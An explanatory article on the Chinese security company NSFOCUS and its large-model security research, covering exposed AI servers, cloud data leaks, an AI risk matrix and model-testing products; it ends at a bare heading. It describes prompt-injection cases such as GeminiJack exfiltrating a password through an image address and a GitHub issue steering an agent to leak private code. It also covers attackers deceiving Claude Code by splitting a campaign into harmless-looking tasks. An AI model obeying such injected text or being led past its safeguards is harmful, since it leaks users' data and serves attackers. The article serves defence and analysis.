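# NSFOCUS's research publications and WeChat channel on large-model security

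## NSFOCUS, its laboratories and its publications

NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) is a Beijing-based cybersecurity company that sells security products and services. Its laboratories publish research on the threats those products address. Some of that research now concerns large models (大模型), the usual Chinese term for large AI models, most often language models. The publications cover how attackers can break into or mislead these models, and how both attackers and defenders use them.

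NSFOCUS was founded in April 2000, and its shares have traded on ChiNext, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's board for growth companies, since 29 January 2014. According to the company profile in its 2026 brief on data leaks from cloud services, *全球云上数据泄露风险分析简报（第九期）*, NSFOCUS has more than 40 branches in China and subsidiaries in Silicon Valley, Tokyo, London and Singapore. Its customers include government bodies, telecom operators, banks, energy companies, internet firms, schools and hospitals.

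The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", where a system causes no harm, and "security", where it is protected from attackers. Most of the work NSFOCUS classes as AI *anquan* concerns attackers, but the term also covers a model's own faults, such as invented facts or answers that break Chinese content rules, which the company counts among its risks. Translating the term as "AI safety" would lead English readers to expect a different literature.

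### The laboratories

Xingyun Laboratory (星云实验室) works on cloud security, covering cloud computing, virtual networks and "cloud-native" software, meaning applications designed from the start to run in the cloud. NSFOCUS says the laboratory's research led to two of its commercial offerings, one for cloud security in general and one for cloud-native systems.

Xingyun, a cloud laboratory, studies language models because companies that install an open model often run it and its surrounding software on rented cloud servers. One wrong setting can give strangers access to the whole system. Xingyun's researchers scan the internet for such systems and count them. They measure exposure, meaning that anyone can reach a service from the public internet, whether or not it is vulnerable.

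Tianshu Laboratory (天枢实验室) applies AI to the work of defenders. XCon's *循万变·见未来* (2024), a preview of talks at a Chinese security conference, describes a proposal by Zhang Runzi, a researcher at the laboratory, to rebuild security software around a large model that would act like a computer's operating system. Security staff face more information than they can read, and Zhang wanted to automate more of the reading, with a sliding scale for how people and machines divide the work. The talk also covered risks, including hallucination (a model's invention of false statements) and failure when an adversary attacks the model itself. One researcher's talk does not establish the laboratory's official programme, but it fits the division of labour that the company's publications suggest, in which Tianshu builds with AI and Xingyun studies AI systems as targets.

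Other NSFOCUS teams supply material. Fuying Laboratory (伏影实验室) tracks hacking groups, and in 2025 it disclosed one that targeted Chinese scholars of international relations and marine technology. A threat intelligence centre watches the markets where criminals sell stolen data. The Innovation Research Institute (创新研究院) publishes the cloud briefs, which begin with Xingyun's name and description.

### Where NSFOCUS publishes

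The largest publication is an annual report of about 180 pages with the running head 网络安全 2026 ("Cybersecurity 2026"). Its counts run to 31 December 2025, so NSFOCUS cannot have finished it before January 2026. In its closing pages, NSFOCUS describes it as the ninth such report in nine years and offers it to companies and public institutions as a reference for planning their own security. The first part covers policy in China and the United States. The second presents measurements of, for example, open network ports and data on sale. The third and longest covers individual fields of technology, from cloud services to cars and satellites, with two chapters on AI.

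This breadth makes the report uneven as evidence. The measurements in the second part are first-hand, but they come largely from the company's own scanning platform and threat intelligence centre, and nobody outside can rerun them. The AI chapters open with incidents that other organisations discovered, which NSFOCUS retells without footnotes. They then describe the company's own products in the same tone as the rest.

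The Xingyun briefs are shorter and more regular. The ninth covers November and December 2025, and a leftover heading in it refers to September and October, which suggests that an issue appears every two months. Each brief collects recent data leaks from cloud services around the world. The ninth describes ten. NSFOCUS attributes four to flaws in large models and AI applications, three to lost credentials or tampered software components, and three to serious vulnerabilities in other software. Each entry gives the incident's date and scale, a narrative and a technical analysis. These are followed by a category from a scheme by the American telecom company Verizon, a table of the attacker's techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, and links to sources. Advice on prevention comes at the end of the issue. The technical detail suits security engineers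 more than managers.

The briefs are easy to compare because they share a fixed form, but that form also makes it easy to carry mistakes over from one entry to another. In the ninth issue, the entry on Gainsight, a software supplier whose connection to the Salesforce customer database let intruders in, has a technique table that describes stolen Amazon cloud keys, copied databases and a private code store at the software company Red Hat. These details match a different attack, by a group called Crimson Collective, which 绿盟科技 recounts in the annual report. Someone seems to have pasted the table from an earlier entry. The narrative above it is unaffected, but a reader who relies on the tables alone would learn about the wrong attack.

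The company's English site brings some of its Chinese research to readers outside China, including possible customers of its overseas subsidiaries. *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* is typical of the site's articles on large models. It is written for businesses that run open models such as DeepSeek on their own machines, and it cites Xingyun Laboratory on the resulting leaks.

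The WeChat account 绿盟科技研究通讯 (roughly, "NSFOCUS Research Newsletter") is harder to cite than any of these. WeChat is China's main messaging app, and organisations use its "official accounts" to send articles to subscribers. Each article has its own web address, but general search engines index the articles poorly, and most readers find them through the app's own search or a shared link. An account's profile in the app names the organisation that registered it. It remains unclear which department edits 绿盟科技研究通讯, when the account began and which articles on large models it has carried.

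In the annual report, 绿盟科技 cites four WeChat articles in support of its study of exposed AI software. The footnotes give only web addresses, with no title, date or account name, so a reader who wants to check a figure has to open each link to find out whether the article comes from 绿盟科技研究通讯 or another account. An account can also delete an article at any time.

The ninth brief has the same weakness in two entries, one on passwords and keys left in Docker Hub, a public library of ready-made software packages, and the other on a flaw in ChatGPT. Each entry gives a single WeChat link as its source and doesn't link directly to the original evidence. The security company Flare discovered the exposed passwords and keys, and a group that 绿盟科技 calls OpenSecurity discovered the ChatGPT flaw.

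### AI for security, and the security of AI

NSFOCUS treats the use of AI to defend computer networks (AI赋能网络安全) and the protection of AI systems themselves (保护AI自身安全) as separate subjects. Each has its own chapter in the annual report and its own product line.

The first line is 风云卫 (Fengyunwei), a large model that NSFOCUS trained for security work, together with a set of AI agents. An AI agent is a model that plans steps and uses tools or other software to reach a goal. In the annual report, 绿盟科技 describes more than 20 of them, and the main ones follow the order of a security team's day:

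- A detection agent takes samples of network traffic that ordinary equipment let through without an alert. It decodes anything in a common encoding, extracts what looks like an attack, judges whether it is new or a variant of a known one, and gives it a risk score.
- A triage agent sorts the alerts that the equipment did raise and discards false or trivial ones.
- An investigation agent starts from one event, picks out clues and suggests the next things to check. The analyst chooses from the suggestions or types a different instruction.
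- A response agent drafts a plan, marks the dangerous steps, prepares a way to undo them and asks a person to confirm. It can then isolate a machine or block traffic through other tools.

The company's evidence for all this is thin. Its example for triage is a screen showing 33,600 alerts reduced to 323 recommended events, a cut of 99%. That would save a lot of reading, but it matters more how many real attacks the agent discarded, and NSFOCUS does not report that. The company also writes that it retrained the model on millions of examples for this task while reducing it to about 100,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Language models have billions. If the figure is right, the alert filter is probably a small specialised classifier that shares a brand name with the large model. Elsewhere in the chapter, NSFOCUS is more cautious, writing that AI still hallucinates, handles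 unfamiliar cases badly and needs constant expert supervision.

The second line is 清风卫 (Qingfengwei). 金融界's *绿盟科技两日收盘涨幅偏离值累计30.36%，公告称AI安全业务尚处起步阶段* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes it as a product range for assessing the risks of models and agents, protecting them, responding to attacks on them and auditing their actions.

The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" recur throughout the company's work. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly or hide it in a web page or document that the model later reads for someone else. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The two can look alike, but a person who uses a jailbreak usually wants a forbidden answer, whereas hidden instructions can make a model act against its own user.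 The danger is greater when the model is an agent, because an agent can act on what it reads. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and every connection adds to what an injected instruction can do.

NSFOCUS offers guardrails and red-team testing, among other things, to counter these attacks. A guardrail (安全围栏) is a filter that inspects a model's inputs and outputs and blocks some of them. Red-team testing means attacking a system as an adversary would, so that its owner learns of its weaknesses before a real attacker does.

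The two subjects overlap more than the product names suggest, because a defender's model also needs the protection that 绿盟科技 sells in its other product line. 风云卫 is itself a large model with agents and tools, and its job is to read material that attackers wrote. In another chapter of the annual report, 绿盟科技 notes that malware writers have begun to plant prompt injections in their code to mislead AI systems that analyse it.

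### The commercial interest

NSFOCUS earns money by addressing the problems it describes, which is normal in security research because much of it comes from vendors. This commercial interest does not make the measurements wrong, but it does affect which problems the company studies and which remedies it recommends. For instance, the annual report's chapter on protecting AI ends by introducing "mainstream" protective products without mentioning any rival manufacturer.

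The company also funds outside research. It runs the "Kunpeng" research fund with the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional body for computing. The 2024 guide for applicants, published by CCF (2024), lists AI security as one of four research directions, alongside data security, cloud security and attack-and-defence research. Projects last one year and receive, in principle, at least 80,000 yuan. Applicants must be full-time staff of Chinese universities or research institutes, with a doctorate and a senior title. One stated purpose is to bring outside research into the company's products. Project leaders must be able to sign a confidentiality agreement, so some results may never become public.

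NSFOCUS's revenue from AI security is uncertain. The company had to issue a notice of abnormal trading after its closing share price outperformed its benchmark by a cumulative 30.36% on 1 and 2 December 2026. According to 金融界, NSFOCUS told investors on the evening of 2 December that its AI security business was at an early stage, that the business model, standards and pace of demand were still unproven, and that the business made up a small share of revenue. The company had good reason to be cautious, since a listed firm that promotes a fashionable business during a price surge risks trouble with regulators. The notice is a useful corrective to the research publications, which present large models as already an urgent concern for every industry.

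According to the same article, the company's AI security orders totaled 117 million yuan in the first half of 2026, with telecom operators accounting for about 40% and finance for about 30%. The article cites the half-year report for the total, but it ends with a notice that AI generated it from third-party data, so the total should count as unconfirmed until someone checks it against the report.

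If the figure is correct, it is compatible with the December notice. The article's revenue figures imply half-year sales of about 812 million yuan, so the orders would equal roughly a seventh of that. However, orders are signed contracts and become revenue only as the company delivers. The total also does not show how much customers spend on protecting their models, because 金融界 treats 风云卫 and 清风卫 together as the company's AI security business and does not divide the orders between them. NSFOCUS does not report AI security revenue separately.

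## Exposed AI systems, data leaks and attackers' use of AI

NSFOCUS's first-hand figures on exposed AI systems come from internet mapping, a way of counting machines on the public internet without asking their owners. A scanner goes through network addresses and tries the ports (numbered connection points) that a given kind of software usually uses. When a machine replies, the scanner compares the reply with a library of fingerprints, such as a login page's title, an icon or a fixed phrase. Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware, is easy to spot because it replies to a plain web request with the words "Ollama is running". The researchers then look up the address in one list to find its country and in another to find the cloud company that owns that range of addresses.

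A fingerprint can match the wrong product, and a decoy that researchers set up to attract attackers can be mistaken for a real server. One installation may be counted more than once if it responds at several addresses. The recorded country is where the machine is, which may not be where its owner is.

### What Xingyun counted

Xingyun Laboratory chose which open-source AI products to look for based on how active each project was and how many stars (public bookmarks) it had. Its worked example is Dify, a platform for building chatbots and agents by connecting a model to documents and tools. NSFOCUS counted about 58,000 instances, or running copies, worldwide. China had 30,349 (52%), followed by the United States, Japan, Germany and Singapore, and the five countries together had 86%. Alibaba Cloud hosted 43%, Tencent Cloud 25%, Amazon's AWS 17% and other cloud companies the remaining 15%.

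Those hosting shares add up to 100%, leaving none for copies on companies' own servers. Xingyun probably excluded such copies, in which case Alibaba Cloud's 43% is a share of cloud-hosted copies only, and taking 43% of all 58,000 copies, or about 25,000, would overstate how many it hosts. Alibaba and Tencent's combined share (68%) is also larger than China's (52%). This is possible because both companies run data centres abroad, but it is another reason not to multiply the percentages by the total.

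In a separate count in the annual report, 绿盟科技 found 36,167 model services in China that anyone could reach, mainly running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and GPT models. The company describes the growth as rapid but gives no figure for the previous year. It also doesn't say whether the 36,167 include any Dify installations, so adding the two counts could count some services twice. The company found about 3.75 million exposed data services in China, such as MySQL and Redis databases, roughly a hundred times the number of exposed model services.

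Neither AI figure is a count of vulnerable systems. People put Dify online so that colleagues or customers can use it, and a stranger who finds a copy may get no further than a login page. A researcher could call that copy vulnerable only after finding that it lets people in without a password, or that it runs a version with a known flaw that the owner's settings leave open. A scanner can sometimes read a version number from outside, but proving that a flaw works usually means attacking somebody else's machine. Even a confirmed vulnerability wouldn't show that anyone had broken in.

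Some counts include only reachable systems that may also be vulnerable. In its ninth brief, 绿盟科技 cites the mapping company Censys, which in December 2025 found more than 87,000 reachable copies of the database MongoDB that were possibly vulnerable to a flaw called MongoBleed. The Dify figure doesn't take vulnerability into account.

### Servers without a password

The Beijing security company Qi'anxin (奇安信), which also sells protection for large models, mapped 8,971 Ollama servers and found that 6,449 were active. It reported early in 2025 that 88.9% of the active servers, about 5,700, were "running naked" on the internet, meaning that anyone could use them without logging in (奇安信, 2025). The company warned that strangers could steal computing power, read data or delete the model files. It added that automated scripts had already found open DeepSeek servers and overloaded some of them.

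The editor's preface to the same magazine applies the 88.9% figure to all privately deployed large models, which the measurement doesn't support. The scan covered only Ollama servers reachable from the internet, so it missed models kept on internal networks, such as a hospital's. Applying the figure to the 58,000 copies of Dify would also be a mistake, because Ollama had no login of its own at the time and owners who wanted one had to add it with other software. The figure dates from the first weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and NSFOCUS gives no equivalent share with either of its later counts.

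For some software, though, being reachable is nearly the same as being vulnerable. Ray is a framework for spreading AI work across many machines. As 奇安信 explains, it accepts commands over the web without checking who sent them. The security company Bishop Fox reported this as a critical flaw in 2023. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, replied that it had always meant Ray to run inside a protected network.

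The annual report covers a later campaign against Ray, which the security company Oligo disclosed in November 2025. NSFOCUS describes mass break-ins on more than 230,000 clusters exposed to the internet. It doesn't say how many of them the attackers actually got into, so the 230,000 is more safely read as the number at risk.

### The tally of 38 data leaks

For the annual report, Xingyun also sorted 38 data leaks from cloud services by cause. All occurred between January and October 2025. NSFOCUS calls them "typical" cases but doesn't say how it chose them. They may come from the laboratory's own briefs, which also cover only selected cases.

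NSFOCUS attributes 50% of the leaks to misconfiguration (a wrong or missing setting), 27% to system intrusion and 13% to social engineering (tricking people). It also attributes 10% each to basic attacks on web applications and to lost or stolen credentials, which brings the total to 110%.

The error is probably in the last two causes, which would then share a single 10%, or four incidents, rather than account for 10% each. Half of the 38 incidents is 19, and 27%, 13% and 10% of them round to 10, 5 and 4, for a total of 38. With 10% for each of the last two causes, the total would be 42. NSFOCUS might instead have counted some leaks under two causes, but it doesn't mention doing so.

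Seventeen of the 38 leaks (45%) involved AI components. NSFOCUS takes this as a sign that new AI software has raised the risk considerably. The count doesn't establish this, because there is no figure for an earlier year to compare it with and a laboratory already studying AI systems chose the cases.

NSFOCUS also counts leaks in which no AI component was at fault. Its main example is VyroAI, a company with three AI apps called ImagineArt, Chatly and ChatbotxAI. In September 2025, researchers found one of the company's log databases open to anyone, with 116 gigabytes of live records covering between two and seven days. The records included what users had typed and the tokens that kept them logged in. With a token, an attacker could take over an account, read the whole chat history or buy AI services without permission. NSFOCUS took the case from the news site Cybernews and notes that leaks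 of this kind are not attacks on the model. Open databases are an old problem, but chatbot logs are more sensitive than most because people tell chatbots private things.

DeepSeek made much the same mistake in January 2025. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz noticed unusual open ports on several of its web addresses and found a database behind them with no password. It held about a million lines of logs, including chat histories and keys. 绿盟科技 lists this as a data leak, while 奇安信 treats it as a danger averted because DeepSeek took the database offline soon after Wiz's warning. Neither company establishes whether anyone else had copied the data before then.

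In the same entry, NSFOCUS writes, without giving a source, that attackers flooded DeepSeek with up to 3.2 terabits of traffic per second and knocked its website out for 48 hours. XLab, a laboratory at 奇安信, monitored attacks on DeepSeek that month and published their dates and methods, along with the names of two botnets that took part. XLab's account is the better source on the attacks, though it doesn't confirm the 3.2 terabits.

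### One incident in a Xingyun brief

The ninth brief opens with Wiz's research on AI start-ups that left their credentials on GitHub. The entry is fairly typical of how Xingyun covers incidents that others discovered.

It begins with the date and the scale, which it gives as 65% of the leading private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. Since 65% of 50 is not a whole number, Wiz must have used a different total, which 绿盟科技 does not give.

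The narrative then explains that companies had left API keys and access tokens, which programs use to log in to other programs, in public code. Many were in places that ordinary scanners skip. GitHub keeps earlier versions of files, so a key deleted from the current version remains in the older ones. Wiz searched these histories, along with deleted branches and employees' personal projects. One token in a deleted branch could have given access to nearly a thousand private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies had no result.

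In the technical analysis, 绿盟科技 blames the leaks on a start-up culture that puts speed first and on outdated scanning tools. Scanners look for keys in formats they already know, so they can miss keys from new AI providers, which use their own formats. Notebook files are especially risky because they store code, comments and results together, so a programmer who prints a key while testing may save it without noticing. The analysis is useful, but readers can't tell which points are Wiz's and which are Xingyun's.

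The table of attack techniques at the end of the entry is reasonable. It lists unprotected credentials, staff names taken from code and the abuse of trusted connections. The Verizon category NSFOCUS chose, "basic web application attacks", is harder to defend, because nobody had attacked a web application and NSFOCUS itself blames misconfigured cloud assets in the entry's title.

The brief later describes almost the same fault on Docker Hub, where Flare found 10,456 packages containing at least one secret. More than 4,000 of the secrets were keys to AI services. NSFOCUS files that case under "lost and stolen assets", a category Verizon uses mainly for things like missing laptops and documents. If Xingyun sorted the 38 leaks the same way, the 50% share for misconfiguration depends a good deal on who sorted them.

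The brief also uses the word "incident" broadly. It counts the ChatGPT flaw as one, although OpenSecurity's researchers found it in a test, with no reported victims. ChatGPT let users build custom versions that could call outside web services. The researchers wanted one to call an internal Azure service that gives login tokens to machines in Microsoft's cloud. ChatGPT accepted only encrypted web addresses, so they gave it one of their own that redirected to the internal service. That service required a particular label on each request, which they added by typing it into a settings box meant for passwords. ChatGPT's server then returned a token for managing Azure resources. The attack relied very little on the model's judgement. As 绿盟科技 notes, this is a familiar type of web flaw, in which an outsider gets a server to make requests on their behalf.

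GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise, was a true prompt injection. An attacker shares a document with an employee and hides instructions in it in invisible text. The employee never opens the document but later asks Gemini to summarise the week's shared documents, and Gemini treats the hidden text as a command. It searches the employee's mail for a password and puts the password in the address of an image. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the password to the attacker. The security company Noma found the flaw while testing the product, and Google changed the design before the details came out in December 2025. NSFOCUS's title nonetheless states that the flaw led to leaks of company data.

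绿盟科技 expects attackers to join such steps into longer chains. An injected prompt would make an AI application run code, the code would escape from its container (the sealed-off space in which cloud software runs), and the attacker would end up controlling the whole cluster. In a test for a large company, 奇安信's testers worked in the opposite direction. They broke in through an ordinary internet-facing system, took over the administrators' gateway, and reached the model last, a route that guarding only the prompt would not cover.

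### Attackers' use of AI

NSFOCUS's annual report also covers attackers who use AI. Its main cases are all second-hand and vary widely in how much the AI did.

Microsoft's incident response team found the SesameOp malware in July 2025 on a network where intruders had set up long-term access for spying. Malware normally contacts a server that its owner controls, and defenders watch for such traffic. SesameOp instead used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service that lets programmers build on OpenAI's models. The malware collected encrypted commands from the service, ran them, encrypted the results and left them there for the attackers to pick up. To a defender, the traffic would look like a company program using a well-known AI product. AI itself played very little part in the attack. NSFOCUS's account doesn't describe a model writing or deciding anything, and the attackers exploited no flaw in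 OpenAI's systems. Microsoft and OpenAI shut down the account and key involved.

NSFOCUS cites OpenAI and the security company Volexity for reports that state-backed groups used ChatGPT to write tailored phishing emails and simple malicious code. It adds that the American cybersecurity agency CISA counted at least five such groups in 2024 and 2025, but it doesn't name them or give a reference. QiAnXin describes an earlier case from OpenAI's reports, in which the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT to look for default passwords on industrial equipment and to write scripts. The attackers in the Ray campaign also had a model write scripts for different versions of the software. NSFOCUS mentions surplus comments and patchy error handling in that code, which are plausible traces of a model but also appear in code that people write in a hurry.

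In September 2025, the American company Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, its programming agent. The attackers told the agent that they worked for a legitimate security firm, broke the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless, and connected the agent to its tools through MCP. According to NSFOCUS, the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each round. NSFOCUS doesn't name the attackers, but Anthropic had attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state.

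NSFOCUS says more about the Asian Winter Games, held in Harbin in February 2025. It repeats the claim by China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center that the US National Security Agency used AI agents to launch 270,000 attacks on the games and on infrastructure. Investigators reportedly found 136 signs of AI behaviour and identified three American operatives from their coding style. The company publishes none of these signs and no code sample, so readers can't judge the attribution. It presents the centre's account as settled fact and calls the episode the "defence of Harbin".

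### AI that finds software flaws

Attackers and defenders both want AI that can find software flaws, attackers to break in and defenders to fix them. 奇安信 describes an early experiment from April 2024, in which researchers at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 public descriptions of 15 known flaws. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them, while the other models and ordinary scanners in the test exploited none.

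NSFOCUS writes in the 2026 annual report that its model detects 99.2% of flaws such as buffer overflows and SQL injection, with a false alarm rate below 2.8%. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the memory set aside for it, and in SQL injection, an attacker slips commands into a database query. The claim covers finding flaws in code, not exploiting them. The company doesn't describe the code it tested or say whether the model had seen similar examples in training.

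It also doesn't define "false alarm rate", and the definition matters a lot. Suppose a program has 10,000 sound pieces of code and 20 flawed ones. If 2.8% of the sound pieces set off an alarm, the model would report about 280 false flaws alongside the 20 real ones, and an engineer would have to check about 15 reports for each real flaw. If the company means that 2.8% of all reports are wrong, almost every report would be worth reading.

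## Risk lists, model tests and claims for protective products

NSFOCUS classifies the risks facing AI systems in its AI LLM Risk Threat Matrix (LLM stands for large language model). It introduced the matrix in 2024 and added 14 risks at a product launch on 22 January 2026. According to NSFOCUS (2026), the matrix has five layers and covers a model's training, deployment and use. The identity layer covers who may use a system and what they may do. The application layer covers the software around a model, and the model layer covers the model's own answers and faults. The other two layers cover the data a model learns from or looks up and the infrastructure it runs on.

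| Layer | Added risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unauthorised access through MCP | Someone uses an MCP tool to reach resources that should be closed to them |
| Identity | Privilege escalation | An agent acts beyond its authority because nobody limited its rights properly |
| Identity | Agent identity spoofing | An attacker's program poses as a trusted agent |
| Application | MCP tool poisoning | Malicious text in a tool's description changes the model's behaviour |
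| Application | MCP hidden instructions | Special tags or encoding conceal such text |
| Application | MCP "carpet-bombing scam" | A tool's description changes after the user has approved it |
| Application | MCP instruction override | Malicious instructions replace a tool's proper function |
| Application | Environment injection | An agent reads malicious instructions in outside material |
| Application | Unexpected code execution | An agent runs code that nobody intended it to run |
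| Application | Multimodal injection | An attacker spreads instructions across several media, such as text and images |
| Model | Multimodal content violations | Forbidden content escapes detection by spanning several media |
| Model | Goal manipulation | Crafted input turns an agent away from its original goal |
| Model | Cross-modal hallucination | A model produces false or contradictory content in different media |
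| Data | Cascading hallucination | An error in shared memory spreads from one agent to others |
| Infrastructure | None | |

Five of the additions concern MCP, six concern other weaknesses of agents, and three arise when a model handles several types of media. NSFOCUS explains the additions by tracing how concerns have changed since 2024, when the main worry was what a chatbot might say. In 2025, companies began connecting models to their business systems through MCP and had to decide which tools to trust. For 2026, NSFOCUS expects attackers to target an agent's goals, and it calls defending those goals "intent sovereignty".

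MCP brings its own risks because a model learns what a tool does from the tool maker's description. That description becomes part of the model's input, so a dishonest maker can put instructions in it. A user who approves the tool may never see the description, and the maker can change it later. Security researchers call such a change a "rug pull", and "carpet-bombing scam" is probably the same term translated into Chinese and back. In systems with several agents, one mistake or one impostor can also mislead the other agents, because they share memory and hand work to each other.

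NSFOCUS's announcement wrongly spells out MCP as "Multi-Agent Communication Protocols", confusing MCP with multi-agent communication. According to 绿盟科技, the company's own 风云卫 uses a different protocol, A2A, for messages between agents.

The 14 additions are a poor guide to how much the danger has grown. Tool poisoning and hidden instructions are nearly the same attack, and the descriptions include no estimate of likelihood or damage, although NSFOCUS promises that the matrix will help companies set priorities. A related table in the annual report lists 14 main concerns for 2024 and 24 for 2025, including all 14 from 2024. NSFOCUS chose the entries from notable incidents and each year's popular technical topics, so the table mostly reflects what security researchers were paying attention to.

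*Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper from outside the company, describes an algorithm, based on "NSFOCUS Risk Matrix v1", that sorts threats into four levels.

### One risk from cause to control

The annual report describes a real flaw that allowed environment injection, one of the additions. In May 2025 the security company Invariant disclosed a weakness in the way agents used GitHub through MCP. An attacker could post a problem report containing malicious instructions on a public project. If a developer then asked an agent to deal with the report, the agent would follow the instructions and send out code and keys from the developer's private projects.

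绿盟科技 gives two causes for the attack. The agent could not distinguish the developer's task from the attacker's instructions, since it received both as text. It also held the developer's GitHub credentials, which gave it access to all of the developer's projects, and MCP offered no way to restrict that access more finely. 绿盟科技 writes that the attack completely bypassed GitHub's permission controls, but this doesn't fit its own explanation, because the agent used access that the developer had granted.

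绿盟科技 does not match each risk to a control. The advice that fits this case appears later in the annual report, where the company recommends giving users and agents the fewest rights they need, limiting how often they can call a service and disabling high-risk operations. An agent with access only to the public project might still have obeyed the attacker, but it would have had nothing private to send. Restricting access helps less when a task requires both public and private material.

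### Comparison with the OWASP list

The best-known list of this kind is the ten-entry list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Trend Micro, another security company, names seven of the entries in a document about its product: prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information, flaws in suppliers' components, "improper output handling", "excessive agency", weaknesses in the numerical indexes that models use to look up text, and uncontrolled use of computing resources. The other three in the 2025 edition are data and model poisoning, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

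Most of these OWASP risks have a counterpart in the NSFOCUS matrix, but NSFOCUS divides them more finely. OWASP has one entry for prompt injection, whether the attacker types the instructions directly or hides them in other content, while NSFOCUS has at least six. OWASP's "excessive agency", where a model has more power to act than it needs, covers much of what NSFOCUS added to the identity layer. OWASP's list of ten is short enough for a manager to remember and write into a contract, but the longer NSFOCUS list is more useful to a tester.

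NSFOCUS also gives "non-compliant content" a separate entry, which OWASP does not. A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public has to worry about answers that break content rules even when no attacker is involved. OWASP's list includes "improper output handling", which means that ordinary software passes on a model's output without checking it. NSFOCUS's "unexpected code execution" covers only part of that risk.

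### Four lines of defence

In the annual report, 绿盟科技 arranges its advice into "four lines of defence" (四重防线), which follow a model from development into daily use.

During development, a company either buys a commercial model that has passed a security assessment or tests an open one itself. It keeps an inventory of the system's frameworks, code libraries and datasets so that when someone finds a flaw in a library, it can look up which of its models are affected. It also checks the training text for poisoned data, private information and copyright problems.

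Tests before launch come in three forms. An automated check compares the model with Chinese standards, a risk assessment tests for the risks on the OWASP list in realistic settings, and a red team reports how serious each weakness is and how to fix it.

Once the system is in use, protection has five layers: central management of the hardware, identity checks with minimal access rights, guardrails, monitoring of the application's behaviour, and data protection. 绿盟科技's advice on data protection includes using homomorphic encryption for training data, which allows calculations on the data without decrypting it. This method has generally been far too slow for training large models, and 绿盟科技 names no customer who uses it for that.

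The last line is ongoing operations, which include written procedures, named responsibilities, constant monitoring, supplier checks, and the registration and labelling that Chinese rules require.

All this would be a lot of work for a small firm, and the annual report doesn't suggest where to begin. NSFOCUS's *Building a Full-Lifecycle Defense System for Large Language Model Security* (2025) does. It puts legal compliance first, then content filters, prompt design, fine-tuning, training and finally data security, on the grounds that budgets are limited and the technology is still maturing. It also separates companies that run their own model from those that call someone else's over the internet. Compliance has to come first for a company that can't launch without approval. Leaving data security until last is harder to justify, because NSFOCUS attributes half of the cloud leaks it classified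 to misconfiguration.

### How AI-Scan tests a model

AI-Scan is the company's product for testing models before launch. According to NSFOCUS, the user enters a model's API address, name and access key, and chooses one of four built-in templates for content compliance. AI-Scan works with more than 140 commercial and open models. It sends questions to the model and grades the answers by matching them against set patterns, checking for a refusal, or using "intelligent evaluation", which probably means another model grades them.

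NSFOCUS advertises a library of more than 100,000 test cases that simulate 21 types of attack, though the same product page also lists 22 subcategories in seven categories. The company promises to finish a single task in under 30 minutes. Running the whole library in that time would require about 56 answers per second, more than many commercial services allow one customer, so a routine test probably uses a fraction of the library. That is fine if the test cases are well chosen, but it means the library's size is a weak sign of how thorough a test is.

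AI-Scan's content tests follow the 31 risk categories, in five groups, of China's national standard. NSFOCUS says the tests include both questions a model should refuse and questions it should answer. Without questions it should answer, a model that refused everything would get full marks.

AI-Scan also looks for malicious code in 15 model file formats and for known flaws in the software around a model. NSFOCUS gives conflicting figures for the components and vulnerabilities this second check covers. Its annual report lists 13 components and more than 450 vulnerabilities. NSFOCUS uses the phrase "450+ model components" in the overview on its English product page and in its October 2025 release. Further down the product page, it refers to components in the life cycle of "13 LLMs", with more than 3,000 vulnerabilities.

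The Chinese version makes the most sense. A list of 13 components that includes Ollama, Ray and LangChain is plausible, and a translator could easily have attached the 450 to the wrong noun and changed "13 components" to "13 models". The 3,000 is harder to explain, but it may be a later count or include flaws in ordinary web software. NSFOCUS hasn't reconciled the figures, so a buyer should ask for the list.

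Developers can also train a model until it passes any fixed question bank. The company's separate red-team platform is meant to avoid this by combining more than 70 attack templates with a generator that writes new prompts to suit the customer's business. It can also hold longer conversations that lead a model step by step towards a forbidden answer. New questions are harder to prepare for, but scores become less comparable because two models may not face the same test.

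### The DeepSeek test

NSFOCUS's *Hidden Dangers of Security Threats in the Tide of DeepSeek*, published during the excitement over DeepSeek in early 2025, reports a test that used AI-Scan. The test compares Llama3.3-70B, a model from the American company Meta, before and after "distillation" by DeepSeek's R1 model. Despite the paper's title, it does not test R1 itself. In distillation, developers train one model on the answers of another so that it picks up some of the other model's abilities.

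The test covered data leaks, content compliance, application security and resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks. NSFOCUS presents the results in a chart and concludes that the distilled model did significantly better in almost every area. It suggests that distillation may make models more secure.

The article doesn't state how many prompts NSFOCUS used, how it scored the answers or whether it repeated the test, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain the improvement. If the content questions followed Chinese rules, part of the improvement may also have come from training on a Chinese model's answers, which would tend to raise scores on those questions without making the model harder to attack. A test of one pair of models is too little to support a general claim about distillation.

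In January 2026, researchers led from Fudan University in Shanghai published a much broader test, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covered GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Doubao 1.8, Qwen3-VL, Gemini 3 Pro and two image generators, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. The researchers combined standard benchmarks with deliberate attacks, tests in several languages and checks against regulations, and ranked the models by safety.

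GPT-5.2 did consistently well, while the other models were strong in some kinds of test and weaker in others. All the models did substantially worse under attack, even those with good results on standard benchmarks. NSFOCUS's article covers only a single pair of models, too few to show such a pattern. The Fudan ranking will soon be out of date as companies replace their models, but the gap between results on ordinary tests and under deliberate attack is a reason to be careful with any single safety score.

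### The guardrail's 99%

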